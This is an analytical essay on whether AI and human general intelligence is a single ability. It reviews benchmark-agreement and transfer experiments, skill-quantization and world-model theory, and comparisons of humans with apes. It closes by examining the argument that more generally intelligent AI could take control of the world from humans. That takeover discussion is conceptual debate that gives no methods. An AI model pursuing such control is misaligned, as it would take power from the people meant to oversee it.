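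Kendall's τ measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the same models. If there are no ties, it is the share of model pairs that the two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before training to 0.76 after it, so two benchmarks agreed on average on 76% of model pairs before and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The share of variance explained by the first principal component rose from 70% to 86%, and to 93% among models from the Qwen family alone.

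Some of the unevenness in ordinary test scores therefore comes from how well each model was prepared. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found a similar result when models practised by reinforcement learning instead of studying training examples. Model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, which had differed, became much more similar.

This is the best evidence that AI models differ in potential along one main dimension. But it has several limits:

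- The models ranged from 70 million parameters to 14 billion, and the first component rose with the amount of computing power that went into a model's original training. Larger networks may simply have more room to learn anything.
- Zhang and colleagues measured each model's score after training, not how much it had learned. A model that knew a lot at the start counts as having high potential, whereas Chollet's formula would mark it down for that.
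- Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice questions about language, science or common sense. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which the training behaved oddly, for instance because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. Those may be the benchmarks on which potential was most uneven.

Even with equal training, the mathematics benchmarks agreed less well with the science ones (0.66) than with each other (0.84).

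### The deep world and the contingent world

Even if one dimension describes most of the differences between models, either of Epoch AI's two explanations could be correct. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, while in a "contingent" world, developers work on each skill separately because customers want models that can do many things.

The two worlds differ in transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task from training on another. If a company in the deep world trains a model to do better at mathematics, the model should also get better at law. In the contingent world, its legal work stays the same until somebody pays to improve it.

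AI has resembled each world at different times. AlphaGo fits the contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep one, because training them only to predict the next word of ordinary web text let them beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world for today's models, citing the "Claudiness" in its benchmark data and developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries. It concedes that developers might spend this way even if training transferred very well.

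The breadth of new models such as GPT-6.2 Astra does not settle the question. A student who passes exams in 11 subjects may be a quick learner or may have had 11 tutors, and the results look the same either way. To tell which explanation fits a model, we would need to know what it was trained on, and AI companies rarely publish that. We also can't tell from breadth how long progress will last. Epoch AI expects models to keep improving across the board even in the contingent world, as long as developers can keep paying for each improvement.

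### Training on one subject and testing on another

Researchers can get around the secrecy by training open models themselves. If they train a model only on mathematics, any change in its scores on other tasks must come from that training or from how they tested it.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics and found that in most of them the gains in mathematics had not carried over to other subjects. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one with RL and the other with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model.

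The RL copy improved from 30% to 41% at programming and from 43% to 58% on graduate-level science questions. The imitating copy, trained on the same problems, did almost as well in science, at 56%, but fell to 22% at programming and from 69% to 42% at following instructions. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) likewise found that models tuned on mathematics did not become good at programming, nor did models tuned on programming become good at mathematics.

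Gains from RL do not always transfer to other subjects either. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models trained by RL with their versions before that training. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in others, but results varied widely between models. Two sizes of one model, both trained on code, gained 30 and 25 points at programming. In other subjects, the smaller one lost 23 points and the larger one gained 24.

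Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a small model, each on 40,000 problems from one field. The copy trained on mathematics improved at programming as well, but both it and the copy trained on code got worse at questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains transfer between tasks that call for similar patterns of reasoning. Mathematics and programming both proceed by exact steps, whereas a legal question may require someone to weigh conflicting evidence in a long document.

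Similarity between tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because the starting model matters too. Cheng and colleagues used RL to train Qwen and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model of similar size, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The table gives some of the models' scores before and after training, in per cent.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
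| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming contests | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Use of software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Questions about a conversation | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen improved at planning and got worse at using tools, and Gemma did the opposite. In a purely deep world, every score should have risen in both models, while in a purely contingent world only the first row should have changed much. Gemma gained just 2 points in mathematics, so it had little improvement to transfer, but its scores on other tests changed by as much as 26 points.

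Some of these changes probably have little to do with ability. It is hard to see how mathematics problems could teach a model to answer questions about a conversation, yet Qwen's score on that test more than quadrupled. Qwen3-14B-Base had not yet been trained to behave as an assistant, so its scores can depend heavily on how questions are asked and answers are marked. On the planning test, it scored 11% in Huan and colleagues' study and 54% in Cheng and colleagues'. After RL on mathematics, it scored about 65% in both. The apparent transfer was therefore 55 points in one study and 12 in the other, mostly because their starting scores differed.

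Other experiments find more transfer than one might expect. According to *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model that trained on games improved by 21.8% at algebra, although it remained poor at the games. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated guarantees of accuracy for models trained in one field and tested in another. In nine of the twelve pairings, the guarantee was better than for the untrained model. Training in any of the other fields helped with general reasoning, while database queries were the hardest to improve by training in other fields.

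### What passes from one task to another

Oddly, a model got better at algebra by practising games it never learned to play well. Similarly, in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the copy trained on medicine, law and other knowledge-heavy subjects got worse at those subjects but better at mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests improved performance in mathematics and programming almost as much as reinforcement learning on mathematics did.

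In these cases the models can hardly have learned much new mathematics from training. More likely, they already knew how to solve many of the problems, and practice of almost any kind made them use this knowledge more often. If so, part of what looks like transfer is better use of existing abilities. Similarly, a nervous student may do better in every exam after a few weeks of practice papers in one subject.

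Cheng and colleagues propose a theory of how this works. In their simplified mathematical model, an AI system first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes it more likely to pick strategies that led to rewards, and the change spreads to other problems that the system represents in a similar way. For one training problem, the rule is

new chance of a strategy ∝ old chance × (*boost*)^*c*,

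where *boost* is the factor by which training changed the strategy's chance on the training problem, and *c* is how much the two problems overlap inside the system. If *c* is 0, training on one has no effect on the other.

Suppose a system has two strategies, calculating an answer and recalling one, and uses each half the time. Training on mathematics makes it calculate 90% of the time, so the odds of calculating go from 1:1 to 9:1. On another task with an overlap of 0.5, the odds become √9:1, or 3:1, and the system calculates 75% of the time. The training therefore helps if that task requires calculation, but if it requires recall, the system picks the right strategy only 25% of the time, down from 50%.

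The same change in the system can therefore help with one task and hurt another, which would explain results like those in the table. It also means that closely connected abilities don't always improve together. A change that helps with one task would be less likely to hurt another if the two had no overlap than if they overlapped but needed different strategies.

Cheng and colleagues checked the theory by comparing Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers to each question. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7, as one would expect if training favours some strategies over others. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Those approaches may have been new, or just too rare to turn up in 16 attempts.

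### Many separate skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a neural network learns many separate pieces, called quanta. Each is a fact or a basic skill that the network either has or lacks.

1. Some pieces are useful much more often than others. The chance that a prediction needs the *k*th most useful piece is proportional to *k*^−(*α* + 1), where *α* is a positive number.
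2. Networks learn the most useful pieces first, and larger networks have room for more of them.
3. After a network has learned *n* pieces, the error that it could still remove is proportional to *n*^−*α*. If *α* were 1, learning twice as many pieces would halve that error.

The third step matches the well-known observation that the average error of language models falls smoothly and predictably as they get larger. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem out of 500 unrelated subtasks and trained small networks on it. The networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, but their average performance improved smoothly. So smooth overall progress does not show that a single ability is gradually getting stronger.

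The evidence from real language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that models suddenly became able to predict some words once they were large enough. For most words, however, the predictions improved at several sizes. The researchers suggest that many small skills contribute to predicting a typical word. That may be right, but one broad ability that slowly improved would also produce gradual gains.

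Later work keeps the idea of separate skills but drops the assumption that networks learn them independently. In the "Domino" model of *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a network starts to make progress on one skill when it finishes another. This fits some, but not all, published measurements of how error falls with network size and training time somewhat better. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes studies in which language models learned the components of a task before the task itself, and in which broad training supplied what a network needed to learn a narrow skill. This resembles mutualism, the theory that a child's abilities help one another grow. If skills help one another in this way, a developer would still have to train a network on each skill, but later skills would take less training.

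### A shared map

Another possibility is that very different tasks all draw on the same knowledge of how the world works, as all of Beth's journeys draw on the same map. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have something like Beth's map, whatever its design. By a world model, they mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

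- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- It is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent always has at least two actions to choose from, and their effects do not change over time.
- The agent can pursue goals that consist of up to *n* steps, and it always chooses the same action in the same circumstances.
- On every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the best possible agent. If *δ* is 0.5, for example, it does at least half as well as is possible.

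If *P* is the true probability that an action has a certain result, anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out an estimate of *P* that is wrong by no more than

√(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

Suppose a lever turns on a light half the time, and the agent does at least half as well as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps. Then *P* is 0.5, *δ* is 0.5, and the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so one can infer from the agent's choices that the true probability is between 40% and 60%. For goals of up to 401 steps, the error is at most 0.05.

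The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals that it can't achieve together. For example, a tester might let it choose between getting the light to come on at most 30 times in 100 pulls and getting it to come on more often. A competent agent will choose the second. The tester then raises the number until the agent switches, at about 50.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action does not need a world model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. The original theorem does not cover agents that see only part of their surroundings, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to them.

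The theorem means that Alice could not keep memorising routes forever and remain ignorant of the town. If she could drive well between any two places, by way of any others, her choices at each corner would contain all the information in Beth's map. This is a good reason to expect some transfer, since a system with an accurate world model has what it needs to pursue goals it never trained on. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan.

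But the theorem doesn't show that the world model is a single thing. The model could be a long list of probabilities that the agent learned one at a time, just as a mapmaker can survey each street separately and still produce an accurate map, so the theorem is compatible with Michaud and colleagues' separate pieces. It also concerns new goals in a familiar environment, and Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of what causes what. Beth can use her map to get anywhere in her own town, but if she moves again she will have to learn another, and the theorem doesn't cover how quickly she could do that.

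## Did general intelligence give humans their power over other animals?

The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement credits "the sheer versatility of our minds" for machines that fly faster than a peregrine falcon, which can dive at 240 miles per hour, and go deeper than a sperm whale. Natural selection can't have specifically prepared people to build these machines, because their ancestors rarely had to build anything more complicated than a spear. People must therefore be able to build them because of an unusual ability to learn.

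Human power over other animals is the main example of a single capacity that brings power, and people often use it to argue that more intelligent machines would gain power over humans. But the claim that intelligence gave humans this power is easy to make true by definition. The website Intelligence Explosion defines intelligence by the achievement of goals, as Legg and Hutter do, then says this intelligence let humans dominate all other species. That is like saying a team won the league because it was good at winning matches. To explain human power, we have to name something people had before they were powerful.

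### Lions and tools

A 2017 conversation between Baumann and Gloor began with the statement "Intelligence is the only advantage we have over lions." Baumann objected that people owe their advantage to weapons, which took thousands of years of cultural evolution to develop. A single human without technology does not rule the Earth any more than a single lion does.

Gloor replied that early humans and their relatives had driven large animals to extinction on several continents. Baumann was uneasy about treating this as an achievement, because a species does not act like a single agent. Humans took up a new way of life, and some animals died out because they were not adapted to its effects.

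Gloor then distinguished people's innate mental abilities from what those abilities let them do after a lifetime of learning and practice with tools. Culture has greatly increased what people can do with their innate abilities. For example, farming gave some people time to specialise, and printing let knowledge accumulate. Lions can't use any of this, so Gloor suggested that there is a threshold of intelligence, somewhere between chimpanzees and humans, above which a species can benefit from culture.

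Baumann, who would call the capacity to achieve goals "power", described the same facts differently. Billions of people have made each human more powerful by building tools and passing on knowledge, but nobody has done this for lions. In Baumann's view, there appears to be a threshold only because people made the tools for people.

Gloor asked whether there could then be a world full of tools for lions in which lions made people's lives miserable. Baumann said this was physically possible, at least for chimpanzees or elephants, although nobody would have a reason to build the tools. Gloor also asked what a tool for inferior minds would be like, since the whole point of cognitive ability is to make the most of whatever tools are around. Baumann thought this was fair but doubted that tools were the whole point, since elephants have bigger brains than people and do little more with tools than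 scratch themselves with branches.

Baumann concluded that the disagreement was mostly about words. Much of it was, but Gloor also made the empirical claim that chimpanzees would not get very far even if society did its best to educate them.

Gloor also claims that tools make intelligence more useful. General ability helps little in a simple environment with few tools, so a lion would eat Einstein but perhaps not a local hunter who knew about lions. It helps much more in an environment with varied tools, plenty of information and a lot left to discover. Gloor suggests that early culture created such an environment, so natural selection increasingly favoured intelligence.

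Poker seems to be a counterexample. Players have better training tools than they used to, but Gloor thinks the best player's edge over the average one has probably shrunk. Gloor answers that poker is a narrow game in which people have already made the easy discoveries. That may be so, but the example also suggests the kind of tool matters. A calculator helps people who are bad at arithmetic catch up with those who are good at it, while a programming language gives a further advantage to people who can think of something to program.

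### Vinding's reply

Vinding thinks the brain gets too much credit for humans' power over other animals. Without limbs or tools, even a person with a competent brain could not escape from a lion. Humans have an upright walk, vocal cords, skilful hands and a brain that can absorb culture, and they needed all of these to build the tools that now keep lions away. Vinding argues that the word "intelligence" obscures this because it can mean either cognitive abilities or the ability to achieve goals. Cognitive abilities are only some of the things that help people achieve their goals, along with others such as good looks and an attractive voice.

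Vinding also regards cognitive abilities as tools. In this view, RNA is a tool that built another tool, DNA, and DNA helped build the brain's many structures, which are also tools. There is "just a bunch of hacks", with no special ingredient called intelligence. Similarly, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby writes in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2023) that evolution packed the mind with powerful "tricks, hacks, and heuristics".

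Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from the book *Reflections on Intelligence*, that the same goes for technology. Intel's engineers use computers to design faster chips, which go into the computers that help design the next ones. Human ingenuity plays many roles in this process, but it is only one component of a large system of tools.

Vinding also applies the comparison with GDP to growth. People do not expect GDP to explode once it reaches a certain level, and Vinding sees no more reason to expect this of intelligence. Progress instead crosses many separate thresholds. For example, better materials let people harvest more energy, which leads to better knowledge and still better materials. Vinding even thinks that world GDP is a better indicator of a randomly chosen person's ability to achieve goals than that person's IQ. This is plausible for many goals. For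 instance, an average person today can cross the Atlantic in a day, which even the greatest genius of the Middle Ages could not do.

Gloor cited John von Neumann, whose mathematical achievements were far beyond what an average brain could manage. Vinding agrees about the mathematics but doubts that von Neumann would have been any good at taking over the world. Von Neumann reportedly wanted to drop bombs today rather than tomorrow, and Vinding does not think someone suited to world domination would talk like that. One remark is weak evidence of what someone could have done, but Vinding is surely right that mathematical genius and political skill are different.

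Calling everything a tool does not explain why some sets of tools achieve so much more than others. Lions also have DNA and complicated brains. Vinding's list of human advantages is more informative, but the items on it don't matter equally for everyone. A person who can't speak or use their hands can still become a great physicist in a society built by others, whereas a chimpanzee with excellent hands can't. Hands and voices may have mattered much more before any such society existed.

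### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, we would expect them to do better on all kinds of mental tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school. All three groups did the same 16 tasks, some about objects and some about other minds. The table shows the percentage of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

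| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Tracking a reward that changes place | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Using noise to find a hidden reward | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution someone has shown them | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
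| Pointing to get a reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, but they did twice as well on the social ones. The biggest difference was in learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, which children use to acquire most of the other abilities that set adults apart from apes.

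The result counts against a uniform advantage but is consistent with a fairly general one. The children were better at three of the four tasks about cause and effect, so Herrmann and colleagues allow that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes of all kinds, including the thoughts and intentions that cause people's behaviour.

The ages also make the comparison difficult. The chimpanzees were 10 years old on average, while the children were toddlers with most of their development ahead of them, so equal scores do not show equal potential. A defender of general intelligence could say that the children's advantage in reasoning had yet to appear. The cultural explanation is that children pull ahead later because of what they learn from other people. Testing toddlers can't show which explanation is right.

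The tests may also be too crude to detect some differences between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes despite having much smaller brains. Chimpanzees also understand other minds better than their scores suggest. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked in advance at the place where someone wrongly believed an object was.

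Social skill isn't enough by itself, either. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, but dogs have not built anything.

### Knowledge that accumulates

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that human success comes mainly from culture. According to a reader's summary in the comments on the online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, Henrich points out that chimpanzees beat people on some tests of working memory and at games that require unpredictable moves. But people are much better at learning by demonstration, and they live in larger groups, so useful techniques can build up over many lifetimes. Most people can learn arithmetic, for example, although few could have invented Arabic numerals.

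A simple calculation shows how much difference copying could make. Suppose each generation of a species invents *a* new techniques and passes on a share *r* of those it already has. The number of techniques settles at

*a*/(1 − *r*),

where each generation loses as many as it invents. If a species invents one technique per generation and passes on half of what it knows, it ends up with 2. If it passes on 99%, it ends up with 100. A species that is ten times as inventive but passes on only half ends up with 20, so the good copiers have five times as many techniques as the brilliant inventors.

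The formula also shows how a society could lose technology without anyone becoming less intelligent. If *r* falls from 99% to 90%, the number of techniques falls from 100 to 10. Henrich describes isolated peoples who lost the ability to make complex things such as boats when their populations became too small. He also describes European explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably. These cases are good evidence for the importance of culture, because both groups presumably had much the same natural abilities.

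The timing fits as well. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the great leaps in knowledge and technology therefore happened between early and modern humans, whose brains are similar. Vinding thinks these leaps cannot be repeated because both went from nothing to something. A species can begin to accumulate knowledge only once, but that does not rule out other thresholds, and Vinding leaves open whether there are any.

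The essay also notes that the human case is a sample of one. Chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, which quite often kill them. Cleverer animals don't generally seem to control the others, as we would expect them to if power grew in proportion to intelligence. This fits Gloor's idea of a threshold better than the idea that power rises steadily with intelligence.

Still, large brains must have been useful long before there were cities. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the last few million years, even though larger brains need much more energy and make birth more difficult. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes two leading explanations for this runaway growth: competition to outwit rivals and learning from others. In the cultural explanation, better learners accumulate more knowledge, which makes being a good learner more valuable.

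If power depends on the product of what people can learn and what their culture can teach, it makes no sense to ask which contributes more, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a field's area is due more to its length or its width. But we can explain differences in power, just as we can say that two equally long fields differ in area because of their widths. People today are more powerful than people 20,000 years ago mainly because of culture. If a child and a chimpanzee grow up in the same house, the child will become more powerful mainly because of what each was born with. Baumann and Vinding emphasise the difference that culture makes, and Gloor emphasises the difference that natural ability makes once a culture exists.

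### General factors in other animals

If other animals also have some general intelligence, humans might have more of it. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the evidence. It uses *g* for a factor that describes differences between individuals of one species, as in human testing, and *G* for one that describes differences between species.

The evidence for *g* is good in mice, where *g* typically explains 30–40% of the variation in test scores, but it is less consistent in apes. In 2010, Herrmann and colleagues analysed individual differences in their own data and found two factors in the chimpanzees, three in the children and no *g* in either. But another team found a *g* in 99 chimpanzees using a shortened version of the same tests. Since the 2010 analysis found no *g* even in human children, its failure to find one in apes may be due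 more to the tests than to the apes.

One analysis of *G* covered 62 primate species, using records of how often they invented new behaviour, learned from one another, used tools, extracted hidden food and deceived each other. A single factor explained 65% of the variation, and species with larger brains tended to score higher on it. The factor also agreed with a *G* that other researchers had calculated from laboratory tests. Burkart and colleagues argue that this would be surprising if each species had only a separate set of specialised skills. However, *A Modular Mind?*, which analysed individual scores from seven primate species, did not find a general factor.

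Critics replied that a factor is not a mental ability. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction from which we learn nothing about how minds work or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) state their objection in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Thomson's dice support this objection. Burkart and colleagues do have evidence beyond the correlations, because training the working memory of mice raised the animals' *g*. But such training would also raise *g* if many tests shared a few processes, such as attention.

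Neither analysis of *G* included humans, so extending the scale to them is a guess. Social learning is one of the abilities that rise with *G*, so the two can't be treated as rival explanations of human success. Burkart and colleagues favour a cultural explanation, in which general intelligence evolves most easily in animals that can learn useful skills from others.

Orangutans provide some support for this. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, found that zoo-housed Sumatran orangutans solved problems better than Bornean ones, which are less sociable in the wild. Selection for learning from others may therefore also have made Sumatran orangutans better at working things out alone, although two species is a small sample to generalise from.

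Even where animals differ in general ability, those with more of it are not always more successful. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports a link between cognitive performance and survival in the wild, but *General cognitive performance declines with female age* found that in one wild bird species, birds that performed better were less successful at raising chicks.

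### What the human case supports

Comparing humans with other animals does almost nothing to explain why some people score higher than others on mental tests, because nearly everyone has the abilities that set humans apart from chimpanzees.

Vinding uses chess to question a popular picture in which chimpanzees score 60 for intelligence, the average human 98 and Einstein 100. On the Elo scale, which measures chess strength, beginners start at about 300 and Magnus Carlsen has reached 2882, so humans vary enormously at chess. But much of that variation comes from study and practice, so it doesn't measure how much people differ in natural ability.

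The wide range of human achievements is mostly the work of societies rather than individuals. No one person could build both a jet and a submarine from raw materials, and a passenger in either may not know how it works. Human power also comes mostly from societies, since one person alone on the savannah has very little.

The comparison with the falcon and the whale is better evidence of human potential. The same baby could grow up to design aircraft or submarines, depending on what other people taught her, and no falcon could learn to do either. Evolution can't have given her a separate instinct for each job, so humans must have some very broad ability to learn. But that ability could have several parts. A child would not get much further than making a spear if she could reason brilliantly but never learn from anyone else, or if she could copy anything but never improve on it.

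## Does the argument for AI risk need general intelligence to be one thing?

Humans' broad ability to learn is the starting point of a simple argument about AI:

1. Humans control the world because of their general intelligence.
2. AI systems will have more general intelligence than humans.
3. Therefore, AI systems could take control of the world from humans.

Humans control the world in the sense that they can irrigate a desert or wipe out a disease, and that chimpanzees will have forests only if people leave them some. The conclusion is only about what AI systems could do, since whether they would do it depends on their goals.

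The argument also depends on the unstated premise that anything with more general intelligence than humans could do to humans what humans have done to other animals. This premise generalises from a single case.

### The argument in five senses

"General intelligence" appears in both premises, so the argument works only if the phrase means the same thing each time. None of its five common senses makes both premises convincing.

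1. What makes some people score higher than others across mental tests. The first premise fails, because differences between people do not explain why the whole species is in charge. The second is hard to interpret, because an IQ score compares a person with other people.

2. What humans have and chimpanzees lack. The first premise is true, as long as this includes the ability to learn from others. The trouble is with "more" in the second premise. If humans crossed a threshold, crossing it by a wider margin might add nothing. A traveller needs a ticket to board a train, but three tickets won't get her there any sooner.

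3. The breadth of tasks a mind does well now. The second premise has its best support here, since AI systems keep getting good at more things. But human control depends much more on some skills than on others. A machine could beat people at ten thousand tasks and still lack the few that matter for control.

4. The potential to learn new tasks. This version comes closest to working. The first premise is plausible for people who live in a society that can teach them, but the second is uncertain, because today's models need far more training than people do. GPT-3 learned from about half a trillion words, which would take roughly 10,000 years to say aloud, whereas children speak fairly well after three years. A machine with more potential than humans would also still have to acquire the skills.

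5. The power to achieve goals in the world. The first premise is now true by definition, since it credits human control to human power. But the second premise is that AI systems will have more power than humans, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

The simple argument may seem stronger than any of these versions because people equivocate, supporting the first premise with the human potential to learn and the second with the growing breadth of AI systems. But finding the equivocation doesn't show that AI is safe, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

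### Smarter without a scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the second premise. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence is not a single dimension. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is much worse than humans at other things. Kelly compares the idea of a ladder of minds, with AI above us, to the mistaken idea that evolution is a ladder with humans at the top.

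*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but argues that "smarter than humans" still has a meaning. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and judging pitches, and any major-league centre fielder is better than an ordinary person at all of them. We can therefore call the professional a better centre fielder without measuring these skills on a single scale.

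A commenter objected that people know which skills make a good centre fielder but don't understand the parts of intelligence as well. This is a fair objection to the claim that a machine dominates humans at everything, but a machine could be dangerous without doing so. Squirrels are better than humans at remembering where acorns are, but this doesn't let them influence where humans build houses.

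The blog post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* dismisses objections like Kelly's as quibbles, using the parody *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. The parody argues that no machine could be larger than a human, because largeness could mean height, weight or volume, and any machine will surely be larger on some measures and smaller on others.

The parody is a good reply to anyone who thinks a vague word can't describe a real difference. But it works partly because height, weight and volume usually increase together. A lorry is larger than a person on all three, while a mile of sewing thread is longer than a person but much lighter, and few people would call it supersized. The parody doesn't help to answer the critics' question of whether AI will be more like the lorry or the thread.

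Kelly expects AI to be more like the thread, because engineers always face trade-offs. A Swiss army knife, for example, does many jobs passably but none very well. Machines as a group can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine is better than an average person at every physical task, and Kelly expects the same to be true of minds.

Trade-offs stop a general system from beating every specialist built with the same resources, but it can still beat people, whose resources are also limited. A phone takes worse photographs than a professional camera and calculates more slowly than a supercomputer, but it makes portraits faster than any painter and adds faster than any accountant.

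### Gadgets and superpowers

The psychologist Steven Pinker shares Kelly's view that there is no general intelligence for a machine to have more of. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy can be intelligent for a team trying to win and stupid for one trying to lose. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that AI research will produce "just better and better gadgets".

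Aaronson admitted he had no definition of superintelligence, but gave an example. He imagined a computer that could say whatever Albert Einstein would say, but think a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. He then added equally fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, with thousands of copies of each. He thinks they would soon do most of the world's important thinking.

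Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and greater speed would not have made this proposal more practical. Pinker is right that a fast Einstein would not be good at everything. But Aaronson's example includes many kinds of talent and does not depend on any quantity that they all share.

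In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, which Aaronson published a month later, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's superpowers. He argued that no single kind of physiology provides flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, though anyone can imagine a being with all three. He said we will get separate machines for flying, seeing through things and lifting heavy weights, each using its own technology.

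The comparison is good, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. An army with aircraft, radar and tanks could defeat an army with none of them, even though the three don't share a single "superpower". If AI systems could do research, break into computers and persuade voters, those abilities would be equally useful to whoever controlled them whether the systems had acquired them by one method or by three unrelated ones.

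Pinker also doubted that anyone would have a reason to build one machine that did everything, arguing that nobody cares whether the best automatic driver is also a good babysitter. Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic raising the same doubt about a single device for doing sums, playing music, ordering food and talking to friends, all of which people now do with a smartphone.

Events since 2022 partly support both of them. Pinker wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer their email or write a legal brief, and that self-driving cars might be decades away. People now use language models for both tasks, often using the same model for each, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. But the taxis came from many years of work specifically on driving, as Pinker expected.

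### Does more intelligence bring more power?

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis reviews *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that machines much more intelligent than people could bring disaster. Davis questions whether greater intelligence would give machines control. He also objects that Bostrom's equations treat intelligence as a single quantity, and that the prediction of a fast rise from human to superhuman intelligence depends heavily on this simplification.

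Davis also denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Our ancestors' brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without any spectacular gain in power. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent machine would be to a human as a human is to a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant to a mouse. Elephants have much larger brains than mice but don't rule over them.

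The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, answered in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom makes weaker claims than these. He calls the equations illustrations and says that one could instead represent a mind's abilities in many dimensions. He also warns against relying on a single score, because even if we learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, and it might be good only at IQ tests.

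MIRI replies to the elephant example that machines could have much larger advantages than the ones we see between animals, especially in speed. Davis had written that running faster only saves time, since a slow machine can do anything a fast one can, given enough time. But time can decide the result when two sides compete. A chess player who needs ten hours for each move will lose on the clock to a much weaker player. MIRI calculates that a machine thinking a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years' worth of thinking in an hour.

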